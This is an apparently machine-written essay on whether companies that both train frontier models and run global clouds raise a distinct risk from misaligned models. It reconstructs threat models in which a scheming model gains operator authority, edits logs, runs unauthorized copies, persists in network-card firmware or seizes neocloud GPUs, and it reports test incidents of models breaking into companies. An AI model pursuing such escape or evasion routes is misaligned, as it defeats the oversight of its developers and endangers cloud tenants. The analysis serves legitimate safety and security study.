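# The risk from AI developers that also run global clouds

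## Which companies train frontier models and which run the clouds

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. A hospital, bank or government agency that uses a cloud runs its programs and keeps its data in another company's data centers, and pays for what it uses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest public clouds, which any paying customer can use. All three also train artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most advanced general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

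Here, an integrated developer is a company that both trains advanced AI models and runs a global public cloud. A renting lab is an AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains and runs its models mainly on another company's computers.

A company that trains frontier models and runs a global cloud may use those models to help run its data centers, security and internal engineering. The question is whether this creates a distinct danger if the models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend and would not approve. A misaligned model could also do harm at a lab that rents its computing, but it would be running on another company's machines. At a developer that owns its cloud, it might have authority over machines that thousands of other organizations depend on. Few writers have addressed this exact question, and much of the relevant argument comes from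 work on related subjects. That argument depends on knowing what can be controlled in a cloud and who controls it now.

### The layers of a cloud

The bottom layer is the buildings, with their power supply, backup generators, cooling and network cables. Cloud companies own many of their data centers and lease others from property firms. The owner's or landlord's facilities staff decide who may enter, and they can cut the power to a room. Doing so stops the machines there but doesn't reveal any of the data on them.

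The buildings hold servers, including those with the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Each server has firmware, low-level software that starts before any other program. Most servers also have a small separate management computer that lets technicians restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. In an ordinary public cloud, the provider's hardware teams have the authority to do this.

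Another layer of software, called a hypervisor, splits one physical server into several virtual machines so that customers can share it. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer. A cloud customer, or tenant, has full control inside its own virtual machines and can install any program or delete any file there. The hypervisor prevents it from looking into another tenant's virtual machines on the same server. Only the provider can change the hypervisor. Some tenants with very large AI jobs rent whole servers, though the provider normally keeps control of the firmware and the surrounding network.

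The control plane is the software a provider uses to create, connect, monitor and shut down all its machines. When a tenant orders 200 virtual machines in Ireland, the control plane checks the order against the tenant's limits, finds servers with room, instructs their hypervisors to start the machines, connects them to the tenant's network and starts billing for them. Tenants can send requests to the control plane, but only the provider's engineers can change its code.

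Identity and access systems apply to all these layers. They check which person or program is making each request and whether it is permitted. A tenant's administrators decide which of the tenant's staff and programs may use its machines, and for what, while the provider's security teams decide which of the provider's staff and programs may change the hypervisor, the control plane or the identity system itself. Somebody who could rewrite the provider's access rules could therefore gain access to most of the other software layers.

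### Infrastructure users and infrastructure operators

An infrastructure user is a person or model that can run jobs on a cloud but cannot change how the cloud works. An example is an Anthropic researcher who starts a training job on several thousand chips in an Amazon data center. The researcher can stop the job, load any program onto those chips or ruin Anthropic's own data, but cannot access Amazon's hypervisor or other tenants' files without finding a way to break in.

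An infrastructure operator can change the cloud's own software, settings or security rules. For example, an Amazon engineer might release a new version of the program that assigns virtual machines to servers. A mistake or hidden change in that release can affect the cloud's tenants.

The distinction between infrastructure users and operators also applies to models, because a model acts with its account's permissions. An agent is a model set up to act over many steps, such as by running commands or changing code. An agent whose account can only submit jobs is an infrastructure user, while one whose account can change the control plane's settings is an infrastructure operator, whichever company trained it.

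An employee of an integrated developer can be an infrastructure user rather than an operator. A Google researcher who only submits training jobs to Google's machines is a user, and so is a model that does the same work with the same permissions. A large lab that rents machines usually runs its own software to share them among its teams. Anyone who can change that software is an operator of the lab's cluster but still a user of the underlying cloud.

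### Sorting the companies

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, publishes the usual figures for the size of the clouds. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports its results for the third quarter of 2026. Businesses and other organizations spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon received 26% of the spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%.

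| Company | Share of cloud spending, Q3 2026 | Its own AI models | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | Ergo, behind the strongest models | Integrated developer |
| Microsoft | 19% | MAI series, close to the strongest on everyday coding | Integrated developer |
| Google | 16% | Gemini, among the strongest | Integrated developer |
| Alibaba | 4% | Qwen | Integrated developer, based in China |
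| SpaceX, with xAI | 3% | Grok | Data-center owner, with growing outside sales |
| Meta | Not among the companies listed | Llama and Muse | Data-center owner |
| Anthropic | 2% | Claude, among the strongest | Renting lab |
| OpenAI | About 1% | GPT, among the strongest | Renting lab |

The three leaders together hold about 61% of the market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 63% a year earlier, after two years of slow increase. Since then, the market has grown by more than half. Share has shifted mostly among the three, with Amazon down three percentage points and Google up three.

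These percentages measure spending by outside customers, which is only a rough guide to dependence. They exclude the machines that run Google's search engine and Amazon's shop. An hour on an AI chip also costs far more than an hour on an ordinary server, and a customer that spends heavily on training models adds more to a provider's share than a hospital that keeps patient records on a few inexpensive machines.

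Alibaba fits the definition of an integrated developer as closely as the American companies do. It trains the Qwen models and sells cloud services in China and abroad. Haranas puts its cloud revenue from outside customers at $7.1 billion in the latest quarter. Baidu, Huawei and Tencent also train models and run clouds, each with around 1% of the world cloud market. Oracle has 4%, the same share as Alibaba, but has no frontier model of its own.

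Meta and xAI train large models and own very large data centers, which they built mainly for their own use. That is still true of Meta, which is not among the companies that Haranas lists, but it describes xAI less well than it did. SpaceX acquired xAI earlier in 2026, and the merged company entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, in sixth place, ahead of CoreWeave, a specialist that rents out AI chips. The merged company receives 3% of world cloud spending, so it has a real business with outside customers, even if it built its machines to train Grok.

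Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computers, but they probably appear in the ranking of cloud providers because Synergy Research Group defines the market broadly. Its *Cloud Infrastructure Services* includes generative AI offerings along with the rental of machines and software platforms, so a lab that sells programmers access to its models can earn this kind of revenue without owning a server. A place in the ranking is therefore weak evidence that a lab has authority over other organizations' machines. Synergy's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* had already listed OpenAI among the fastest-growing second-tier providers at the end of 2025.

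### How good Amazon's and Microsoft's own models are

Google is the only one of the three large cloud owners that trains a general-purpose model that ranks with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft count as integrated developers because they train advanced models and run global clouds, but their own models rank lower.

Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, as an open-weights model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) reports results on a coding test that the company drew from its own businesses and kept out of the model's training data. Ergo completed 65.4% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It beat both labs' previous generation of models, GPT-5.5 at 55.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.8%, so on this test Amazon is roughly one generation behind.

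The distance depends heavily on the kind of task:

| Test, as Amazon reports it | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| FrontierML, a public machine-learning test | 24.5 | 57.5 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| Amazon's private test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 |

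The four models score almost the same on DeepSWE. On very long tasks, Ergo scores less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra and less than a third as high as Fable. Amazon considers its private tasks the most objective measure because they could not have been in any model's training data. They are also more relevant here, because a model that manages a data center or a large codebase with little supervision has to keep a long piece of work on course. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026), the Agent Arena Index, an outside ranking, placed Ergo fourth among open models on agent tasks and 32nd among all models.

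Microsoft is harder to classify. On November 17, 2026, it released several models, including MAI Code 2, which is for programming. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. The announcement also reports that a smaller security model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats GPT-6 Astra on one cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

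Those coding percentages are averages over four benchmarks, one of them a version of DeepSWE. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), a software directory's summary of Microsoft's announcement, adds that Microsoft has not yet tuned its new coding models for fundamental science or very long agent tasks. Amazon's Ergo slightly outscores Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but falls 40 points behind it on very long tasks. A near-tie on standard coding benchmarks therefore does not show whether MAI Code 2 could handle very long tasks.

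Some evidence suggests that Microsoft is closing the gap at an earlier stage of development. In October 2026 it announced MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had completed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of text and other data. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider. Microsoft made the comparison privately, using its inside knowledge of OpenAI's models. The comparison concerns how well the base models predict data, before the later training that turns them into capable agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was also no longer the leading model, and a month later Microsoft was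 comparing itself with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Microsoft's managers describe the company as still developing its AI capabilities. Suleyman told Reuters that building specialized models for separate fields helps Microsoft catch up with rivals at lower cost, as 凤凰网's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2 挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026) reports. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, described self-sufficiency in AI as a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*.

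A cloud owner whose own model lags can use a stronger one from an outside lab. Microsoft long relied on OpenAI's models in its products. In July 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft was moving some app features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own. So even a company that both trains models and runs a cloud can give authority over that cloud to a model another company trained. Google is the clearest example of a company that could give that authority to its own frontier model.

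### The renting labs' data centers

The labs that rent computing power are arranging for data centers of their own. Engineers measure a data center by the electric power it can draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on the news site The Information, puts the data-center leases that Anthropic had signed by October 2026 at about $530 billion. Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and plans to have 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. The 2028 figure would exceed the capacity of Microsoft's entire Azure cloud in 2023. Anthropic has also turned to neoclouds, which are newer and smaller companies that rent out AI chips. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports 2026 commitments of about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda.

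OpenAI began earlier, in January 2025, when it announced Stargate, a venture with partners including Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that aimed to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. The first site was in Abilene, Texas. In September 2025 the partners named five more sites and put the total planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts.

Most of these figures are for plans that depend on suppliers with limited money. Gibson describes neoclouds with record revenue growth but strained finances. Dinsdale told Haranas that many newcomers to the cloud market will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation. If some of these suppliers fail or are sold, part of this computing could still end up with the large clouds.

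A lab that uses a finished data center does not necessarily control its servers and software. In Abilene, OpenAI has a site largely to itself but is still a customer of Oracle's cloud. If a lab instead leases an empty building and installs its own servers, the landlord controls the building and its power supply, while the lab controls the firmware, the software that allocates the machines, and the rules on who may change them. People at that lab, and any models with the same permissions, would then operate the infrastructure of a fleet that could reach several gigawatts.

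Unlike a public cloud, such a fleet would run only the lab's own models and services. It would hold the lab's data and whatever customers had sent to those services, but no hospital or bank would run its general computing there. A lab that rents its computing would become an integrated developer only if it also rented machines to other organizations worldwide, through its own control plane. SpaceX has already moved partway in that direction with xAI's data centers.

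## The view that combining the two roles creates a distinct danger

According to the distinct-danger view, a misaligned model could do more harm at an integrated developer than at a renting lab, because it might have authority over other organizations' machines and because nobody outside the company could stop it. No author appears to have argued for this view in full, so the version below is a reconstruction. It starts from published work on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that developed it, and adds what a cloud owner has that a renting lab doesn't.

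### What sets internal deployment apart

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe three ways internal deployment differs from a public release: the safeguards may be weaker, some people and programs have privileged access to the model, and the company can put the model to privileged uses. Most of the group work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They call parts of their account speculative because companies publish little about how they use their models internally.

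A company can start using a model internally at any stage of its safety training, including before it has tested the model thoroughly or taught it to refuse harmful requests. Labs already experiment with unreleased "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so a company has a reason to loosen them for its own staff. It also risks less of its reputation than when it sells the model to the public. Owning a cloud does little to change this. If anything, a cloud owner has more to lose from a careless internal deployment, since a failure could interrupt the service its tenants pay for.

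Privileged access means use of a model before its release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A developer might give this access to the whole company, to selected teams or only to a few executives, and it could also give it to other AI systems. An employee who can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, could direct the model to serve the employee's own interests. An integrated developer has more people it might give access to, because it employs the engineers and security staff of a global cloud as well as researchers.

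The privileged uses expand the most when the company runs a cloud. Stix and colleagues describe uses ranging from answering an employee's everyday questions to replacing a whole team with a virtual worker. To do a team's work, a model might need permission to read the company's code and security arrangements and to write and deploy new code. When the study appeared, human engineers normally approved each change, but models could come to write code faster than people can review it. An internal model might also gain access to computing power, data centers, the systems that monitor it, and its own weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model). Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence about which permissions companies grant.

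At a lab that rents its computing power, a model could replace the teams that write training software and manage the lab's cluster. At a developer that also runs a public cloud, it could replace the teams that maintain the cloud's hypervisor, control plane and identity system as well. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the study, lists the ability to "interact with critical infrastructure" among the permissions that an internal model might have. If hospitals and banks use the company's cloud, a model with that ability could affect much more than the company's own systems.

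Stix and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical model whose task is to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so its developers give it more resources and freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down. Each time it secretly gets around one of them, its success reinforces the habit. Eventually the model is scheming, meaning it pursues misaligned aims while hiding them from its developers, and it tries to gain full control of the data centers where its copies run. At a renting lab, those data centers usually belong to another company, so the model would have to break into the provider's systems. At an integrated developer, the model's assigned work might already give it some of that control.

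### The argument in six premises

Suppose that an integrated developer uses its own frontier model to help run its cloud, and that the model is misaligned.

1. The model could hold operator authority over the cloud.
2. The company that runs the cloud also holds the model's weights.
3. The company has spare computing power on which more copies of the model could run.
4. The company keeps the logs that would show misuse.
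5. The company has a channel for sending software to millions of customers.
6. No second company has to agree before anyone uses the authority, the weights, the machines, the logs or the channel.

On this view, this model could do more harm than an equally capable and equally misaligned model at a lab that rents its computing power, and outsiders would be less likely to notice or intervene.

Most of these premises describe what the company has, but a model can't use the company's weights or logs without permission to access them. The most likely way to get that permission is through the identity and access system, since a model that could change its rules could give itself access to everything else on the list. If one identity system covers both the research teams and the cloud, a single grant of authority could be enough. When a lab rents from a cloud provider, each company has a separate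 system for its own staff, so a model with complete control of the lab's system still couldn't change anything in the provider's.

### Operator authority

When an AI lab rents computing from a cloud provider, even a model that operates the lab's cluster would have no authority over the provider's hypervisor and control plane, so it would have none over the provider's other customers.

In *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research treats models that write infrastructure code as a harder case than models that only use the infrastructure, because writing the code gives them many more ways to attack. Companies may still have strong reasons to let models write this code. New networking equipment needs new low-level code, and a model might be able to rewrite existing code to run much faster. Redwood Research is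 unsure how strong these incentives will be, and guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from software that doesn't affect security.

A cloud's owner can grant operator authority to an outside lab's model as well as to its own, so this premise depends on how broad a model's permissions are. Common ownership makes granting that authority easier, because a company can connect its own model to its own systems without negotiating with a supplier or showing its code to an outsider.

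A model could also seize authority over a cloud without being granted it. Redwood Research considers Amazon's cloud security good but doubts that it would withstand vastly superhuman models that put the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of years of human work into breaking it. Renting a cloud without having operator authority over it would give a lab little protection against such models. The argument for a distinct danger is therefore strongest for models that could misuse authority over a cloud but would struggle to seize it from outside.

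### Weights and computing power

Labs that rent computing power hold their models' weights, just as integrated developers do. The weights are on the provider's machines, because they must be in the memory of the chips that run the model, but the lab decides which of its staff and programs may read or change them. So a model at Anthropic could have as much access to its own weights as a model at Google.

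It could also use that access without owning any machines, needing only wide permissions inside the lab. A model with access to the weights and permission to start jobs might run unauthorized copies of itself in the lab's account, which Redwood Research notes it could do without breaking any security rule that Amazon's cloud enforces on customers. A model that prepares training data could corrupt the data for its successors in the same way.

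Computing power is a more mixed case. A lab that rents machines works within an allotment and has to order more if it needs them, and the provider measures and bills for what the lab uses. But these allotments have become very large, and a modest number of unauthorized copies could be hard to find among so many legitimate ones.

An integrated developer also has machines that no customer is using. Cloud companies sell some of this idle capacity at a discount, on the condition that they can take it back at short notice. An operator could assign idle machines to a job that appears on no customer's bill. But few of these machines are likely to have the scarce chips that large models run on, and a paying customer would probably complain if it lost access to its chips, so the extra computing power available to a model may be much smaller than the cloud's total size suggests.

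Owning a cloud may matter more for concealing AI progress. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could make very rapid progress in AI through better software alone. Outsiders would not see the usual warning sign, a build-up of hardware. A developer with its own cloud could produce even fewer signs, because it can move existing machines from its cloud business to its research teams without signing a contract.

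### Logs

When a lab rents machines from a cloud provider, the lab logs what its staff and models do, and the provider records how much of its hardware the lab uses. The provider keeps these usage records for billing and for managing its machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded that a provider could probably tell from such records whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, and could measure how much computing power the work used. They also concluded that the records could help investigators establish who did what after an incident.

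At a lab that rents its computing from a cloud provider, a misaligned model with wide permissions might delete the lab's logs, but it would not have access to the provider's. At an integrated developer, one company holds both sets of records, and a model with enough authority might alter them all. Ownership matters here because it removes a copy that the model could not reach.

A separate cloud provider's records would have shown only part of what a lab was doing. Heim and colleagues found that a provider cannot check what data a customer trains on, or whether it has run a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. An unauthorized copy of a model running within the lab's normal allotment could look to the provider like any other job. An integrated developer can also store its logs where the teams and models that run the cloud cannot change them. The concern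 about logs is therefore more serious at a company where the same permissions allow both running the cloud and editing its records.

### The channel to customers

Microsoft sends regular updates to Windows computers, and Google does the same for Chrome and Android phones. Their cloud customers also depend on software that the companies maintain. A cloud provider can change the hypervisor beneath its customers' virtual machines without the customers having to install anything.

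A lab that rents cloud servers can also reach customers' computers, because customers install its apps and coding tools and accept updates to them. A coding agent on a programmer's computer may have permission to read files and run commands, so a harmful update could do serious damage. But the lab's model would have no way to change the operating system on those computers or the hypervisor beneath other organizations' programs.

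Much of this reach does not depend on owning a cloud. Microsoft could update Windows even if it had never opened Azure, and Apple can update iPhones without renting servers to other businesses. To use these channels, a model would need authority over the company's release process, including the digital signatures that devices check before accepting an update. Owning the cloud does matter for the hypervisor and the cloud's other shared software, because only the provider can change them. The premise is true of Microsoft and Google for both device updates and cloud software. For Amazon it depends more on the cloud, although Amazon also updates the home devices it sells.

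### Agreement from a second company

A lab that rents computing needs its provider's cooperation to keep its machines running. Heim and colleagues describe four roles a provider could play in regulating AI. It could protect a lab's models from theft, keep records of the lab's computing, verify certain facts about that computing, and restrict or shut off access. Their examples of the last role include disabling an AI system whose activity has become uncontrollable. A misaligned model at a lab that rents would not control the company that could disable it. This does not establish how well a provider would perform as a check.

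At an integrated developer, the cloud provider and the AI lab are the same company. Heim and colleagues argued that an AI company should not escape regulation by classing its computing as "internal provisions". Applying the rules to that computing would give a government information about it, but there would still be no second company able to shut it off.

This premise depends on who owns and runs the machines, so wide permissions alone cannot make it true. It applies to integrated developers, but also to Meta in its own data centers. It is nearly true of a lab that installs its own servers in a leased building, where the only outside check would be the landlord's control of the power supply.

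Operator authority can therefore exist without common ownership, and a company with no public cloud can still do without an outside provider. Only an integrated developer's own model could have authority over other organizations' machines with no second company in between. The weights, the computing power and the software channel could make misuse of that authority worse, but a lab that rents from a cloud provider has versions of all three.

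### Writers who name Google, Microsoft or Amazon

It is hard to find published arguments that apply this worry to any of the three large cloud owners by name. Heim and colleagues list Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud among the companies that carry out the most advanced AI research or are partners in it. But they are concerned with how governments can enforce rules on AI developers, and they do not present a misaligned model in charge of a cloud as the reason for those rules. Stix and colleagues cite Google as an early example of a company whose models write much of its code, to support a general point about internal deployment.

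The closest thing to a direct comparison favors Google. Redwood Research uses Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, as its example of a company whose models only use its infrastructure, saying that Google has famously good security and does not rely on an outside cloud. It says the situation seems "basically just worse" for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The remark is in a footnote, has no supporting evidence, and concerns models with a researcher's permissions. It does not settle whether Google would still be better placed if its models could rewrite the infrastructure, which is the case that matters most to the distinct-danger argument.

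Recent incidents have not provided an example of this distinct danger. Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' servers in May 2026 during an outside security firm's apparently misconfigured test, but *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes no role for Google's ownership of a cloud.

### The factual claims behind the argument

Some of the argument's assumptions are common to most work on loss of control. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers highly capable, misaligned models that are inclined to scheme and that a company uses to automate its AI research. According to the paper, a developer could plausibly deploy such a model without knowing that it was misaligned and inclined to scheme, since the model would try to conceal its aims. The paper does not assume that the model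 would carry out every step perfectly or escape detection. The distinct-danger argument assumes a similar model, but one that works on the cloud itself, whether or not it also does AI research.

The argument depends on these factual claims:

- A model capable enough to misuse authority over a cloud could be misaligned without its developer knowing.
- Integrated developers let models change the software, settings or security rules of their public clouds, or will do so soon.
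- The models with this permission include the companies' own, as well as any they obtain from outside labs.
- Authority over the cloud extends, directly or through the identity system, to the weights, idle machines, logs and release process.
- The company's internal approvals, monitoring and separation of duties would fail to stop the model.
- A separate cloud provider would notice or stop at least some misuse that an integrated developer would miss.
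- A misaligned model could do much more harm through a public cloud than through a renting lab's computers and software.

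## The views that ownership makes little difference or makes things safer

There are two ways to reject the distinct-danger view. On the permissions view, the danger depends on what a model may do and how closely people watch it, so it matters little who owns the hardware. On the safer-when-integrated view, ownership lowers the danger because the large cloud companies protect their systems better than many of the firms that labs rent from. Nobody appears to have set out either view in full as a reply to the distinct-danger argument, so the versions here are reconstructions based on work about AI agents, internal deployment and cloud security.

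### Permissions and oversight

Suppose a lab rents its machines and makes a model the administrator of its training cluster. The model can rewrite the code that trains its successors, start and stop jobs, and edit the lab's logs. To the cloud provider, this looks like a customer using machines it has paid for. If the model is misaligned, the lab has lost control of its research, and owning the data center would not have prevented that.

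Labs that rent data centers already rely on models for much of this work. Walsh (2026) reports in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that AI wrote 80% of the codebase behind Anthropic's Claude. This is weak evidence about how much authority the models have, because it doesn't show who approves the code. OpenAI is a stronger example. Models it was testing in 2026 gained full control of some of its research systems, according to The Peak, a news site. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that automatic monitors of the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before those models broke into another company, but OpenAI was not running the monitors during the tests. It could have run them equally well in a rented data center or its own.

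According to an article in Fortune (2026), the main gap in AI policy concerns how companies use unreleased models "inside their own walls". This applies equally to Google and OpenAI.

Some labs that rent also have more authority over the machines than the owner does. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that frontier labs rent "bare metal" clusters, which are whole servers without the provider's hypervisor, from neoclouds, the smaller chip-rental companies. The labs generally give the provider's staff read-only access to the systems. The provider keeps control of the building, the power and some low-level equipment. A model that administers such a cluster has nearly as much control within the lab's own fleet as a model that administers Google's research machines has within Google's.

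A renting lab's model can also work inside clouds that the lab has no stake in, because a cloud owner whose own model lags has a reason to buy a better one. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all gave operator authority to the same outside model, and that model was misaligned, it would have that authority in clouds that make up about 61% of the world market. An integrated developer's own model could reach that far only if its rivals bought it too.

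A capable model may not need permission to access a system. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four things that people tend to confuse: breaking in to a system, breaking out of one, full escape, and insider infiltration. Sourbut says the first two have already happened and treats the other two as hypothetical, though perhaps near. Neither breaking in nor breaking out requires the developer to own a cloud. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies during tests in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

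One test by Nanos and colleagues shows how a model with only a tenant's permissions could gain an operator's. Many AI servers contain a network card with its own processor and operating system, which the provider uses to keep each tenant's traffic separate. By default, Nvidia's BlueField card trusts whoever administers the server, and when a provider rents out a whole server, that administrator is the tenant. At a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server on which a tenant could reach the card. Nvidia's instructions explain how to install new software on the card from the server, and that software would remain after the provider wiped the server for its next customer. A model with an administrator's account on a rented server could do the same without any authority over the provider's control plane.

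That was a configuration mistake, and careful providers turn the setting off. But people at the leading labs expect models to need fewer such mistakes. CybersecAsia's *As more AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that time is running short to secure critical infrastructure before agents become superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). These are forecasts from leaders of labs that rent their computing power. If they prove right, it will hardly matter which company's data center a dangerous model starts in.

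### How the distinct-danger view answers

Someone who holds the distinct-danger view can accept that the harm comes from permissions and still argue that ownership matters, because it makes wide permissions easier to grant. An outside lab has to win a contract first, and the customer may limit what the product can access.

The scale of the harm also differs. A model with complete control of Anthropic's systems would still have to break into Amazon's cloud to reach its other customers, and it might fail or leave traces. A harmful change by the cloud's operator, however, can look like routine maintenance.

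An outside developer's model running in three clouds is harder to answer, because it would combine wide reach with a single point of failure even without common ownership. The best reply is that each cloud owner could monitor a model it had bought rather than built, compare findings with the others and switch to another supplier. This assumes that the cloud owners keep enough staff and independent tools to monitor the model.

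The permissions view therefore seems right about how the harm would happen, but ownership still adds authority over other organizations' machines and removes the second company. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether cloud owners treat their own models differently from models they buy. If they give both the same permissions and monitoring, most of the difference disappears.

### Why an integrated developer might be safer

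Amazon has rented computers to the public for about twenty years, and Microsoft and Google have done so for well over a decade. Each has had to assume that some customers are criminals or foreign spies. A lab that builds its first data center has to learn quickly how to guard against them, while also trying to train the best model in the world.

Some of the difference is in how companies treat outsiders who find security flaws. Nanos and colleagues report that Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses pay researchers six-figure sums for the most serious discoveries and hold live hacking events with prizes of more than $100,000. They criticize Amazon for spending less. They know of only one neocloud, Together, that has a paid program. Most of the others offer at most a contact address for reporting flaws.

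An integrated developer with a strong model can also use it for defense without asking another company. When Nanos and colleagues tried to build demonstrations of known flaws to show providers, Anthropic's Fable refused even simple questions about security and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol eventually refused too, so they had to rely on weaker open models. Google's security staff aren't limited by a rival's refusals in this way, and its Chrome browser team says it has fully automated finding and fixing some bugs. This advantage is greater over neoclouds than over labs that rent their computing, since Anthropic and OpenAI can also use their own models freely.

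Another argument is that ownership matters less when separate divisions build the models and run the cloud. The people who train Gemini and the people who run Google Cloud have different managers and jobs. If their access rules are also separate, a model in the research division is just a user of the infrastructure, with about as little access to the hypervisor as a model at a lab that rents its computing power.

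The large clouds also have a great deal to lose. Of the $168 billion that customers spent on cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, about $44 billion went to Amazon, $32 billion to Microsoft and $27 billion to Google. A hidden change to the hypervisor would threaten that income as soon as customers learned of it. A lab with no cloud customers would risk its reputation and its model sales, but a large cloud would also risk the trust of the thousands of organizations that keep their main systems on its machines.

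### Sutskever's warning and the security of neoclouds

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI and co-founder of the lab Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known support in 2026 for the view that integration makes things safer, though he was not writing about integrated developers. In a short social media post, he warned that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity. His prediction was that the next agents to escape human control would try to seize a neocloud's machines and use them for additional copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially and asked any company with strong security models to help them. This account relies on a paraphrase of the post in *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, an article by MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents. The article includes no reply from any neocloud.

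Sutskever predicts that a rogue model would want the chips and could take them. According to MindStudio, it would want them because computing power is what a model would need most to persist or multiply, and neoclouds have a lot of it behind weaker defenses. There is firmer support for the claim that a model could take the chips.

Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. They looked only for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. One provider had put several tenants under a shared control plane, against the advice of the software's makers, and had not updated much of the software for over two years. In an afternoon, the testers built an attack that let one tenant run programs on another tenant's machines, and they demonstrated it between two of their own accounts. Another customer on that infrastructure was selling access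 to open models. Anyone who took over its machines could have altered the models' answers and sent harmful commands to the coding agents that relied on them.

At another provider, a monitoring dashboard hid other customers' data on the screen, but its access key could retrieve every customer's logs, including those of banks, telecom companies and a national intelligence agency. The logs also showed how busy each chip was, and many were idle. A model could use this information to find unused machines on which to run copies of itself.

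These were the most alarming cases among many providers, so they are weak evidence about the typical neocloud. The companies fixed the flaws, but some were slow or hostile, and one provider's marketing team twice asked for a published finding to be removed or softened. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports a similar judgment from a large customer. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and found only one he would trust with customers' work. He wrote that some of the others "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". Prior believes the one he trusted is Nebius, which had told its shareholders that Databricks had chosen it.

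Market pressures may make the problem worse. Hillier argues, in a short post on a forum for effective altruists, that a price war leaves neoclouds less money for managing risk. New companies also keep entering the market. MindStudio reports that the investor Sarah Guo has pointed out that startups founded to train models or write coding tools are turning to renting out chips. Customers feel pressure to use these suppliers anyway. In *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds*, a talk for cloud security staff, Gladney (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's warning that organizations that avoid neoclouds risk higher costs and slower innovation.

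Renting from neoclouds may also make it easier for a rogue model to run copies of itself on stolen chips. A model normally has to get its weights out of the lab first, which is difficult because a frontier model's weights are a very large file. If the lab runs the model on a neocloud, the weights are already there, and the model would only need to spread from the lab's servers to those of other customers. Anthropic's 2026 commitments to Nscale and Lambda alone come to about $80 billion, so neoclouds are a significant part of its computing supply.

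Some of the help Sutskever asked for may come. SiliconANGLE reported that an August 2026 open letter on cyber defense asked frontier developers to give defenders model access, money, and support during live attacks.

### What the comparison with neoclouds leaves out

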